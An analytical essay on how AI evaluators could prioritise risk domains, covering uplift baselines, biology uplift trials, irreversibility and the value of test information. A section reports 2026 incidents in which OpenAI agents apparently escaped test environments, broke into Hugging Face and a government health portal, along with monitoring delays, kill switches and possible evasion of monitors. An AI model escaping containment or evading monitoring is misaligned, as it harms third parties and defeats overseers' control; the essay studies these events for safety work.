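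The panel's probabilities could be inaccurate even if they rank domains correctly. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accurate prediction. Estimates for 2030 in those tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were for a far larger disaster, with 800 million deaths, so only part of the gap between them and the panel's estimates reflects disagreement. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do, and the panel's members rated their own specialities.

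Expert panels can know a good deal about how an attack works and where it usually fails, but they know much less about how often an unprecedented event will happen or how many people secretly want to cause it. Only 12 of the participants who gave their employer worked in government, where information about hostile groups is most likely to be found, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company. Panellists can correct misunderstandings by reading each other's reasons, but this can't give them facts that nobody in the group has.

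Even a perfectly accurate estimate would be of limited use for choosing tests. Saeri and colleagues point out that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both states building autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. A 21% chance for the whole category doesn't show which actor a tester should assume or which step is the obstacle. The survey seems most useful as a warning against leaving out any domain, since the experts gave each one a real chance of catastrophe.

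### Pathways that nobody has described

Threat models, chains and scenario-based estimates all start from a pathway that someone has described. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that defending only against such pathways fails for autonomous systems. In misuse, the attacker is a person, whose actions other people can try to imagine. An autonomous system chooses its own route, and if it is more capable than the threat modelers, it may well find one they missed. Requiring a describable pathway would then exclude the danger because nobody had thought of that route.

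It is widely accepted that anticipating all the plausible pathways to extreme risk is difficult. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes this point, and the lower-bound problem that Jackson and colleagues describe is a version of it.

Evaluators cannot allocate a test budget to a risk that nobody has described, because a test needs a task, a way of scoring it and some idea of what a bad result would look like. A claim of unknown dangers also doesn't help rank domains if it applies equally to all of them.

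A team could estimate how many pathways its list is missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two groups work separately on a domain, one listing 20 pathways and the other 15. If ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30, and the groups have found 25 of them. If only three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and they have found 32. The estimate is likely to be too low, because people tend to think of and overlook the same pathways, but comparing estimates across domains would show where more pathways are missing.

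Testers can also look for abilities that many pathways would share, including pathways that no one has described. Whatever an autonomous system set out to do, it would probably need to act for long periods without help, get past monitoring or hide its abilities during tests. OpenAI's Research Categories include all three. Testers can check for these abilities without knowing how the harm would happen.

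Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strongest against treating a clean set of results as proof that a system is safe. It is less useful for deciding how to spend a budget, because it gives no reason to choose one specific test over another. A team that accepted both points would spend most of its budget on described pathways and set aside a part for open-ended exploration and these shared abilities. No one has published an estimate of how large that part should be.

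## New harms versus more of the harms that already exist

A probability estimate for an attack includes attacks that would happen without AI. In the invented biological example, about 0.011 attacks succeed each year before the new model arrives, and about 0.024 once the model gives good advice on production. The difference, about 0.013 attacks a year, is what matters for deciding how hard to test the model, because no restriction on the model would prevent the others.

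This difference is the model's counterfactual uplift, or added risk:

uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm with the baseline

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is whatever people would use if they didn't have the model. This situation is hypothetical, so someone has to choose it. Uplift can be expressed as an absolute increase over the baseline or as a ratio to it, and the two can rank domains in opposite orders. A model that makes a $1 billion yearly loss ten times larger adds $9 billion, while one that makes a $100 billion loss 20% larger adds $20 billion. Ranking by ratio gives more priority to rare harms, and a harm that nobody could cause before has no finite ratio.

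### Marginal risk

The idea of "marginal risk", the additional risk to society compared with earlier technologies, closed models or some other reference point, entered the AI debate largely through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Critics feared that open models, which anyone can download and run, would help people build weapons or launch cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues replied that a model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens without adding any danger, because that information is already on the internet.

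To estimate the risk that open models add, an analyst describes the threat and the people behind it, then establishes how much harm already occurs and which defences exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could adapt its defences, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six couldn't show an added risk on their own, but didn't claim that the studies were wrong.

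The method's inventors acknowledge that it applies only to known risks, and they set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. They also did not specify the reference point, and choosing it is most of the difficulty.

### Three baselines

Suppose that 20% of novices can complete some dangerous laboratory task with a new model. All the figures here are invented.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Difference | Ratio |
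|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 20% | 16 points | 5.0 |
| Today's internet, without language models | 6% | 20% | 14 points | 3.3 |
| Best rival model already released | 19% | 20% | 1 point | 1.05 |

OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its biological threshold. With a fixed baseline, the gains from successive models add up. But as time passes, the measured gain includes more improvements that came from elsewhere, such as better laboratory kits. Researchers also can't run an experiment against this baseline, because no control group can use the internet of 2021. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses a later baseline, comparing a model's effect with the productivity of its own researchers in 2024.

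Experimenters usually compare the model with today's internet because they can give a control group internet access, though blocking language models takes some work. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries that search engines now show. This baseline will probably change too, as more ordinary web pages contain AI-written text.

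If developers measure added risk only against the best model already available, every release can look harmless even as the total risk grows. Suppose developers ignore any increase below two percentage points, and ten successive models each raise novices' success rate by 1.5 points over the best earlier model. Every developer can truthfully report a negligible added risk, while the success rate rises from 5% to 20%. A similar problem arises if two developers release equally capable models in the same week. Each can point out that withholding only its own model would not have reduced the risk, although withholding both would have.

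Using rival models as the baseline still makes sense for some decisions. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding a new one prevents little misuse and deprives honest users of it. The developer needs to check, though, that the rival model is available to the same people and that its safeguards are as weak.

This argument also applies only to misuse. An attacker needs one capable model, so a second adds little. Loss of control is different, because each additional system that might escape its developer's control adds another chance of an escape. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, so the first system's existence is no reason to discount the risk from the second.

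OpenAI separates measuring a model from deciding on its safeguards. The 2021 baseline in biology stays fixed whatever rivals release. But if a rival releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that domain. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The overall-risk condition has the same weakness as the two-point rule, since several small reductions could each pass. In late 2026 OpenAI seemed to be moving in the other direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

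A fixed baseline seems clearly better for choosing what to test. A baseline set by rivals' models would take biology off the list once all the leading models were equally dangerous, which is when governments would most need to know how dangerous they were. It would also lead each developer to test mainly the domains where its own model was ahead. That division of labour could be sensible, but only if rivals were testing the other domains.

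### Whether "net new" excludes anything

Read literally, OpenAI's "net new" criterion admits nearly every amplified harm, because a new scale, a new kind of actor or a lower cost is enough to qualify. Suppose AI tools raise yearly fraud losses from $100 billion to $120 billion. If losses have never reached $120 billion before, the harm is new at that scale. Even if the criterion concerns what criminals could have done rather than what they did, stealing that much without AI would have meant hiring more people, and a harm that was previously possible only at a higher cost also counts as new. On this reading, the criterion excludes only harms that AI makes no larger, cheaper or more accessible, so "net new" means little more than "uplift above zero".

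The clause about cost matters in practice. One cyberattack scenario in Meta's (2025) framework involves automatically holding a well-protected company to ransom or stealing its secrets, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such services. People already sell these attacks, so the new elements are the price, speed and automation.

A stricter reading would examine what counts as the outcome. If it is the extra $20 billion of fraud, the harm is new but falls short of OpenAI's $100 billion severity floor. If it is the full $120 billion, it passes both criteria, although $100 billion of it has nothing to do with AI. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle which to use. The consistent choice would be to apply the severity floor only to the extra fraud. That fraud would then fall short over one year and just reach the floor over five, so assessors would also have to choose a period.

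OpenAI requires a domain to involve a net new harm to get onto its main list, yet its "High" capability level refers to abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Only "Critical" refers to a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. The requirement and the levels are consistent if "new" describes the outcome and "existing" describes the route. For example, a novice who makes a known pathogen uses an existing method, but it is new that a novice can do it.

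Whether cybersecurity harms count as net new depends mostly on scale and cost, because OpenAI's main worry at the High level is that automation will increase the volume of existing attacks. OpenAI therefore already accepts amplification as new when the result is bad enough. By the same reading, cheap, large-scale political manipulation would also be net new. OpenAI's stated reason for excluding persuasion is that it falls outside the company's definition of severe harm.

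Even the Critical level doesn't separate new harms from existing ones very cleanly. OpenAI placed Astra there for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance, but skilled hackers have done this for decades. With Astra, one operator could attack more targets and would need less skill, and both are differences of degree.

### An amplified harm against a new one

In a hypothetical comparison, AI raises an existing yearly loss of $100 billion by 20% in one domain. In another, it makes possible a new kind of event, with a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss.

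| | Expected yearly loss without AI | Expected yearly loss with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing harm, amplified | $100 billion | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| New event | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The amplified harm adds four times as much. The two would be equal if the new event had a 4% yearly chance, or if AI raised the existing loss by only 5%. An estimate of 1% for something unprecedented could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. As with domain B earlier, waiting would do little to reduce the uncertainty, because the new event would probably not happen within ten years. Over that time, the amplified harm would cost an extra $200 billion.

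People who favour prioritizing new harms argue mainly that nobody is ready for them. Banks have fraud departments, insurers price the losses and the police know the methods, so they can respond to a 20% rise in fraud by doing more of what they already do. But there may be no institution responsible for handling a new kind of attack. OpenAI makes the related point that past deployments provide a good deal of evidence about existing risks, while a new risk may need significant safeguards against a harm that has never occurred.

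However, novelty is only a rough sign that defences are missing. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for hacking but considerable for sexual images made without consent, though both harms are old. Hackers have long used software to search for security flaws, but defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. People have also long used photo-editing software to make sexual images of others without consent, but open models made it far easier for non-experts to target a specific person, and there was hardly any workable defence.

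They made their judgement about security flaws in early 2024, on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Given Astra's abilities, the judgement now depends much more on that assumption. One way to try to keep the assumption true is to release a specialised cybersecurity model only to vetted customers, as OpenAI has since done.

Part of the argument for putting amplified harms first is that more is known about them. Police and insurers have records of how often these harms occur and what they cost, so assessors only have to estimate the increase. Assessors have no such records for a new kind of harm and have to guess its frequency and cost.

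Existing defences can also fail suddenly when the volume of attacks rises. Suppose a bank can check 1,000 fraudulent payments a day and stops 95% of those it checks, so 50 get through. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200, the 200 unchecked payments also get through, for a total of 250. A 20% increase in attempts therefore lets through five times as many fraudulent payments. Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar concern that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police.

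It therefore seems better not to rank domains by novelty. A team can instead estimate the added harm in each domain, and separately ask whether anyone is already defending against it and how much more they could handle. A new harm will often rank higher on the second question, but it shouldn't automatically get priority.

### What uplift trials have found in biology

Biology has the best experimental evidence on uplift. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Language models gave no significant advantage on the main outcome (5.2% succeeded with them and 6.6% without). The pooled estimate of uplift on a typical task was a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

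Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Partial progress was easier to measure. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A further analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The models seem to have helped novices start and keep going more than finish.

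In molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, trial participants with access to language models requested their first materials sooner. They were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Rodriguez and colleagues compare a mid-2025 model, which recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, with a 2026 model that gets both right. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so some of the difficulty probably came from needing to see how to do things by hand.

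Uplift was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, the novices with models beat the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. The two trials don't contradict each other, because one measured success in a laboratory and the other measured accuracy on written problems. But a domain's apparent uplift can depend as much on the kind of test as on the model.

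No repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

### Where the null result leaves biology in a ranking

Forecasts made before and after the trial's results were known give some idea of how far it should change a ranking. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results came out, the median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who then learned the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their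 estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it.

These figures are for total risk, much of which would exist without AI. The uplift from AI is reflected in how the estimate changes with trial results. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that rise would add 400 expected deaths in 2028, whereas the real result removed 100. The null result therefore justifies lowering biology's priority a little, while a clearly positive repeat would justify raising it by about four times as much. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, but they made that forecast before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the models' mistakes newer ones avoid.

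The trial also covers only part of the threat. In the earlier invented example, multiplying novices' success at the production step by 1.42 would add about 0.0004 successful attacks a year, and multiplying it by 2.62, the top of the trial's range, would add 0.0016. Doubling skilled groups' success at the same step added 0.009, but a trial with novices doesn't measure the effect on skilled groups. Hong and colleagues also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

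More than half of the novices without language models succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so people's lack of experience is weak protection. If they are right, biological misuse is more dangerous than many people assumed, but AI accounts for less of the danger because it has less of a barrier to remove. For anyone who ranks by uplift, that would be a reason to spend more on biosecurity in general, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, but not necessarily on testing models.

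Biology should probably stay near the top of the testing priorities, but the next study should examine something different. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), recommends repeating such trials about every six months and starting now to design trials of expert teams, which are much harder to run. Question sets could once be used to show that a model was safe because it did worse than experts, but most no longer can. He adds that a gap of some months between trials is tolerable only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release. Nobody can do that for a model that people have already downloaded, so an open model needs its trial before release.

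## Speed of onset and irreversibility

Developers can also protect people after release by monitoring how a model is used and intervening when something goes wrong. That may be enough for harms that build up slowly and can be repaired. The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, which OpenAI and Meta share, identifies harms for which intervening later would not be enough.

### Fast harms, permanent harms and permanent decisions

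The criterion is easy to confuse with two neighbouring ideas, so it helps to separate harm that arrives at once, harm that nobody can undo, and a decision that nobody can undo. Each can occur without the others, as in these invented examples:

- An AI-assisted attack stops card payments across a country. The harm arrives within minutes, but banks restore the service by evening and the developer closes the attacker's account.
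- A chatbot recommends a food supplement that slowly damages people's nerves. The damage takes years and is permanent, but the developer can correct the chatbot at any time.
- A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model. Nobody can recall the copies, but the model turns out to be harmless.

OpenAI's criterion covers the payments attack and the nerve damage, but not the decision to publish. Another part of its framework covers that decision, where releasing weights is one of the changes that can require a new assessment of an existing model. This seems the right place for it, because a permanent release makes every domain more dangerous and so doesn't help choose between them.

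"Irremediable" is also narrower than "permanent". Every death is permanent, so a criterion of permanence would include any domain in which people die. Under OpenAI's criterion, a harm is irremediable only if no feasible measure could remedy it. If someone poisons a town's water, the first deaths are permanent, but closing the supply can prevent most of the others.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that these properties matter because risks that have them typically give too little warning, so developers may not have time to react. The important question is therefore how fast the harm develops compared with how fast people can respond.

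### Harm done before anyone can respond

This comparison can be written as a share:

late share = h(d + r) / H

The share of the total harm done before the problem is stopped is h(d + r)/H, where h(t) is the harm done by time t, d is the time until someone detects the problem, r is the time they then need to stop it, and H is the total harm if nobody ever responded. Monitoring can prevent at most the remaining harm. If the share is close to 1, prevention is almost the only thing that helps, and testing before release matters most.

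Suppose criminals use a model to steal $1 million a day, and the developer detects and stops them after 30 days. If they would otherwise have continued for a year, 30/365 of the potential loss, or about 8%, occurs before the developer stops them.

Suppose 100 people catch an engineered pathogen, the total number infected doubles every five days, and 1% of them die. Without a response, 50 million people would catch it and 500,000 would die. Health authorities notice after 30 days and need another 20 to halt the spread. By then 102,400 people have caught it and about 1,000 of them die, which is only 0.2% of the deaths that would occur without a response.

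Comparing these shares makes monitoring look more effective against the pathogen than against the fraud, which is misleading, partly because a share leaves out the size of the harm. At the official US value of $14.2 million for a statistical life, the deaths that come too early to prevent are equivalent to $14.5 billion, nearly 500 times the $30 million lost to fraud. Delay also does far more damage when harm grows exponentially. Responding 15 days later raises the fraud loss by half but multiplies the deaths by eight.

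The bigger problem is that the share assumes the response works. Closing the attacker's account stops the fraud but does not stop the pathogen from spreading. OpenAI warns that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". The share should therefore count all the harm that a response comes too late to prevent, including harm that has not happened yet.

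| Invented case | Total harm without a response | Harm the response fails to prevent | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, stopped on day 30 | $365 million | $30 million | 8% |
| Outbreak, halted on day 50 | 500,000 deaths | 1,024 deaths | 0.2% |
| Outbreak, halted on day 65 | 500,000 deaths | 8,192 deaths | 1.6% |
| Outbreak, final toll only halved | 500,000 deaths | 250,000 deaths | 50% |
| Outbreak, developer only closes the account | 500,000 deaths | 500,000 deaths | 100% |

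A team can multiply each domain's expected harm by its late share to estimate how much harm only prevention could avert. If two domains each cause 100 expected deaths a year and their late shares are 8% and 50%, prevention could save 8 lives a year that monitoring would not in the first domain, and 50 in the second.

An outbreak spreads fast, but there may be time to prevent it because an attack is slow to prepare. Participants in the laboratory trial described earlier had eight weeks for five tasks, so a developer that monitors conversations may have weeks to notice an attacker before anyone is infected. OpenAI accepts monitoring as a safeguard against misuse on the condition that it can stop or catch malicious users "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm". But developers can't see the conversations once people run a model on their own computers, which is a further reason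 to test open models in biology before release.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on a natural area. Building is permanent, whereas preserving the area leaves the option to build later. They showed that if better information is expected, comparing the average benefits of the two options overstates the case for building, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher called the value this comparison leaves out quasi-option value.

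For example, suppose a developer could publish a model's weights now or study the model for a year first. Publishing now would bring $600 million in benefits, and publishing a year later would bring $500 million. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause $5 billion of harm.

- Publishing now is worth $100 million on average: $600 million minus 10% of $5 billion.
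- Waiting a year and learning nothing is worth zero, since the $500 million in benefits equals the expected harm.
- Waiting a year and learning for certain whether the model is dangerous is worth $450 million, because the developer publishes only in the 90% of cases where it is safe.

The quasi-option value is the $450 million difference between waiting with and without the information. Publishing now comes out ahead on a simple average, but waiting is much better if the developer uses the year to test. If the tests never raise a false alarm, they only need to catch more than 22% of dangerous models for waiting to beat publishing now.

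The theory supports delay only for testing, since a year without any learning loses $100 million. It has less force if a rival's equally capable model is already public. The same is true if the problems appear only in real use, although a developer can often learn about those by offering the model on its own servers and withdrawing it if necessary. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if defenders get a useful tool only after attackers have broken into their networks.

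Irreversibility affects the order of testing more than the choice of domains. If a team has time for only one biology study this month, it should usually study a model whose weights the company is about to publish before a slightly more capable one that will stay on the company's servers.

### Slow harms with a point of no return

Meta has conceded that gradual harms can miss the criteria. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that these harms could include an existential catastrophe, caused by incremental progress in AI without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile system. People influence institutions partly through explicit controls, such as voting, and partly because institutions need their work. As AI systems replace human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken until institutions no longer serve human interests.

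A slow process can still become irreversible before people respond, even though it leaves them more time. Monitoring succeeds only if d + r is less than w, where d is the time until the evidence is convincing, r is the time needed to respond, and w is the time until people can no longer reverse the process. If w is 15 years, the statistics become convincing after ten, and new laws take another seven, the response comes two years too late. Losing influence would also make people slower to respond, so r could grow as the deadline approaches.

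The argument's weak point is that it is hard to say when reversal would become impossible. Kulveit and colleagues think people can navigate the risk by anticipating it, moderating the growth of AI's influence and strengthening their own, so they don't regard the early stages as irreversible. A government that depends on AI systems can still decide to replace some of them, at a cost, and voters have reversed many expensive policies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. The mechanism that matters most for setting priorities is whatever makes reversal impossible rather than just costly, and a claim that the drift is "effectively irreversible" needs an explanation of that mechanism.

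OpenAI's criterion can include gradual disempowerment, because a harm can qualify by being irremediable. The measurability criterion is the bigger obstacle. The danger depends on which decisions institutions hand over to AI and how many institutions do so, and no test of a single model would track that closely. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument supports studying how society uses AI far more than it supports adding weeks of testing before a release.

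### AI self-improvement

OpenAI fears that AI self-improvement could cause a hard-to-track and potentially irremediable acceleration, with new abilities and risks emerging faster than its oversight could identify and mitigate them. This acceleration would harm nobody directly, but it would shorten w in the condition above for every other domain.

One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. At the 2024 pace of about 20 weeks per generation, a team could finish an eight-week laboratory trial well before the next generation arrived. At four weeks per generation, two more would arrive by the end of the trial.

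That measure is a poor warning, as OpenAI acknowledges by calling it a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, about three generations will have passed before anyone can confirm that it has been met. OpenAI's other route to Critical is a leading indicator, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. Its High threshold is lower still and requires only a model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on its safety and security investments by the time it reaches High, because they must be in place at Critical. An early threshold makes sense when the response takes a long time to prepare.

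The case that self-improvement is irremediable is weaker, because a developer can stop training. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI did so for 11 days, restarting on 1 October. But acceleration becomes hard to reverse if competitors carry on or if a model copies itself beyond the developer's reach. Self-improvement is therefore best described as potentially irremediable, and the case for prioritizing it rests more on its effect on warning times.

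### How fast OpenAI can detect and stop its own models

The best-documented response times come from incidents inside OpenAI. In July 2026 its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents regained internet access on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the compromised software, and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the activity. Staff had seen some early signs in late May, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

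In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published. The test was also favourable because OpenAI had already used its investigation to improve its monitoring for the behaviours involved. The replay can't show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape, or what staff would have done with the alert.

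A real incident on 20 September is better evidence on both points. An agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first outside reply came at 9:50, the alert followed 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The automatic stop then failed, which caused confusion about whether to stop the run. Staff shut it down by hand at 12:34, 149 minutes after the reviewer saw the alert. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false.

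In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that must authorise a research job before the job can get any model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that once someone orders a stop, the service begins refusing further requests within 35 seconds, regardless of what the job's own code does. If the service fails, it refuses all requests.

| Case | From escape to alert | From alert to stop |
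|---|---|---|
| July 2026, as it happened | 11 days | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
| July 2026, replayed in October | About 30 minutes | Not part of the replay |
| September 2026 | 12 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Control Room, November 2026 | Does not detect problems | At most 35 seconds after the order |

The 35 seconds don't include the time spent deciding whether to stop, which was the slowest step in September. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes the same distinction, and adds that OpenAI has published no independent results and no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or how many alarms were false. Staff who see many false alarms will hesitate longer, and an automatic stop triggered by one would interrupt legitimate work.

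Some detection is still slow. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June, and that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. The company also found that its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some other escapes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found flaws in the monitoring as it stood in July and have not verified OpenAI's fixes.

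### What faster response does to testing beforehand

Faster response reduces the need to test for some harms. Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage an hour until someone stops it. Taking 11 days to stop it, as in July, would cost $264 million, and taking two hours and 44 minutes, as in September, would cost $2.7 million. If staff had received the same alert, used their full 30 minutes and then had Control Room available, the cost would have been about $0.7 million. For a harm that builds up steadily on the developer's own servers, a week of specialist time may now be better spent on speeding up the decision to stop the agent than on another test before release.

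The gain from monitoring disappears when the harm takes only a few minutes or continues after the model stops. If an agent steals passwords in its first ten minutes, an alert at 12 minutes comes too late, and cutting off the agent's output doesn't recover them. Monitoring also can't detect harm until the next check. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that in its most sensitive training runs OpenAI reviews an agent's activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work, and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Developers can't monitor the use of published weights at all. As monitoring improves, these harms should take up a growing share of testing before release.

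Relying on monitoring also makes some tests more important. OpenAI bases how closely it monitors a model on how capable the model is, so it needs capability tests. It also needs to know whether a model can evade monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. If a model can evade monitoring, all the detection times above are too optimistic for it, so a test for that ability should come before any decision to test less elsewhere.

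Danger can also arise during testing, before a model is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, with safeguards reduced to find out what the models could do. Before testing abilities like these, a developer needs a fast way to detect dangerous behavior and a working way to stop it.

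## Measurability and the value of a test result

Whether to spend a month testing for a danger depends on more than how severe, likely, new and fast it is. The team wastes the month if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. Since the 1960s, decision analysts have judged evidence by how much it improves a decision, a measure they call the value of information. Teams can use this measure to estimate what the next test would achieve, which a ranking of domains can't show.

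### What a test is worth

The definition compares two expected losses:

value of a test = expected loss when deciding now − expected loss when deciding after the test

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model that is dangerous with probability q. A dangerous model causes a loss L unless the developer adds safeguards, which cost $10 million and fully prevent the loss. Without a test, the developer's best choice is the cheaper of paying the $10 million and accepting an expected loss of q × L. With a perfect test, it would pay only when the model is dangerous, at an expected cost of q × $10 million.

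If L is $100 million, the results are as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No safeguards | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.50 | Safeguards | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | Safeguards | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

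The test is worth most at a probability of 0.10, where the decision whether to buy safeguards is closest. At 0.95 the developer will buy them anyway, and the test could only reveal the unlikely case in which the model doesn't need them. That model is the least worth testing, even though it would rank first by expected harm. The value of a perfect test is the upper limit for any real test. At a probability of 0.05, no test of this model is worth more than $4.5 million to the developer.

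Reducing a large uncertainty is not always worthwhile. In a standard textbook example, a company bidding for a contract knows only that its own cost lies between 0 and 1 and that its rivals' lowest bid lies between 0 and 2. The second range is only twice as wide, but learning the rivals' bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. A company that knows the rivals' bid can bid just below it, whereas knowing its own cost mostly helps it avoid a few bad contracts. Similarly, even if risk models can show where a new benchmark would reduce uncertainty most, as discussed earlier, the benchmark also has to bear on something the developer can change.

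A test is worth less if the response to it is weak. If the safeguards in the example prevented only half the loss, the perfect test at 0.10 would be worth $4 million instead of $9 million. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which examines a company's programme for evaluating its AI agents, argues that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on it. At that company, findings arrived every two weeks, but engineers changed the live system only three times in five months. This suggests that the company was limited more by repairs than by findings, although a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. A developer whose safeguards staff are already months behind would gain little from more tests in the domain those staff cover.

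### Misses and false alarms

Real tests miss some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. The next table compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $1 billion, keeping the probability of danger at 0.05 and the cost of safeguards at $10 million.

| Test | Value if L is $100 million | Value if L is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $4.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Catches 90% of dangerous models, no false alarms | $4.05 million | $4.55 million |
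| Catches 70% of dangerous models, no false alarms | $3.15 million | Nothing |
| Catches all dangerous models, but flags half of the safe ones | Nothing | $4.75 million |

The test that catches 70% is useful for the smaller danger but worthless for the larger one. With $1 billion at stake, the expected loss is $50 million, so the developer would buy safeguards without a test. A clean result from this test still leaves a 1.6% chance that the model is dangerous. The expected loss is then about $15.5 million, which is more than the safeguards cost, so the developer buys them whatever the result. If the test catches 90%, a clean result cuts the expected loss to about $5.2 million, and the developer can do without the safeguards.

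The test has value here only if it catches more than about 81% of dangerous models. If the loss were $10 billion, it would have to catch about 98%. More severe domains therefore need better tests, if danger is equally likely in each. If the $1 billion danger had a probability of only 1%, the cases for and against safeguards would be about equally strong, and the test that catches 70% of dangerous models would be worth $6.9 million.

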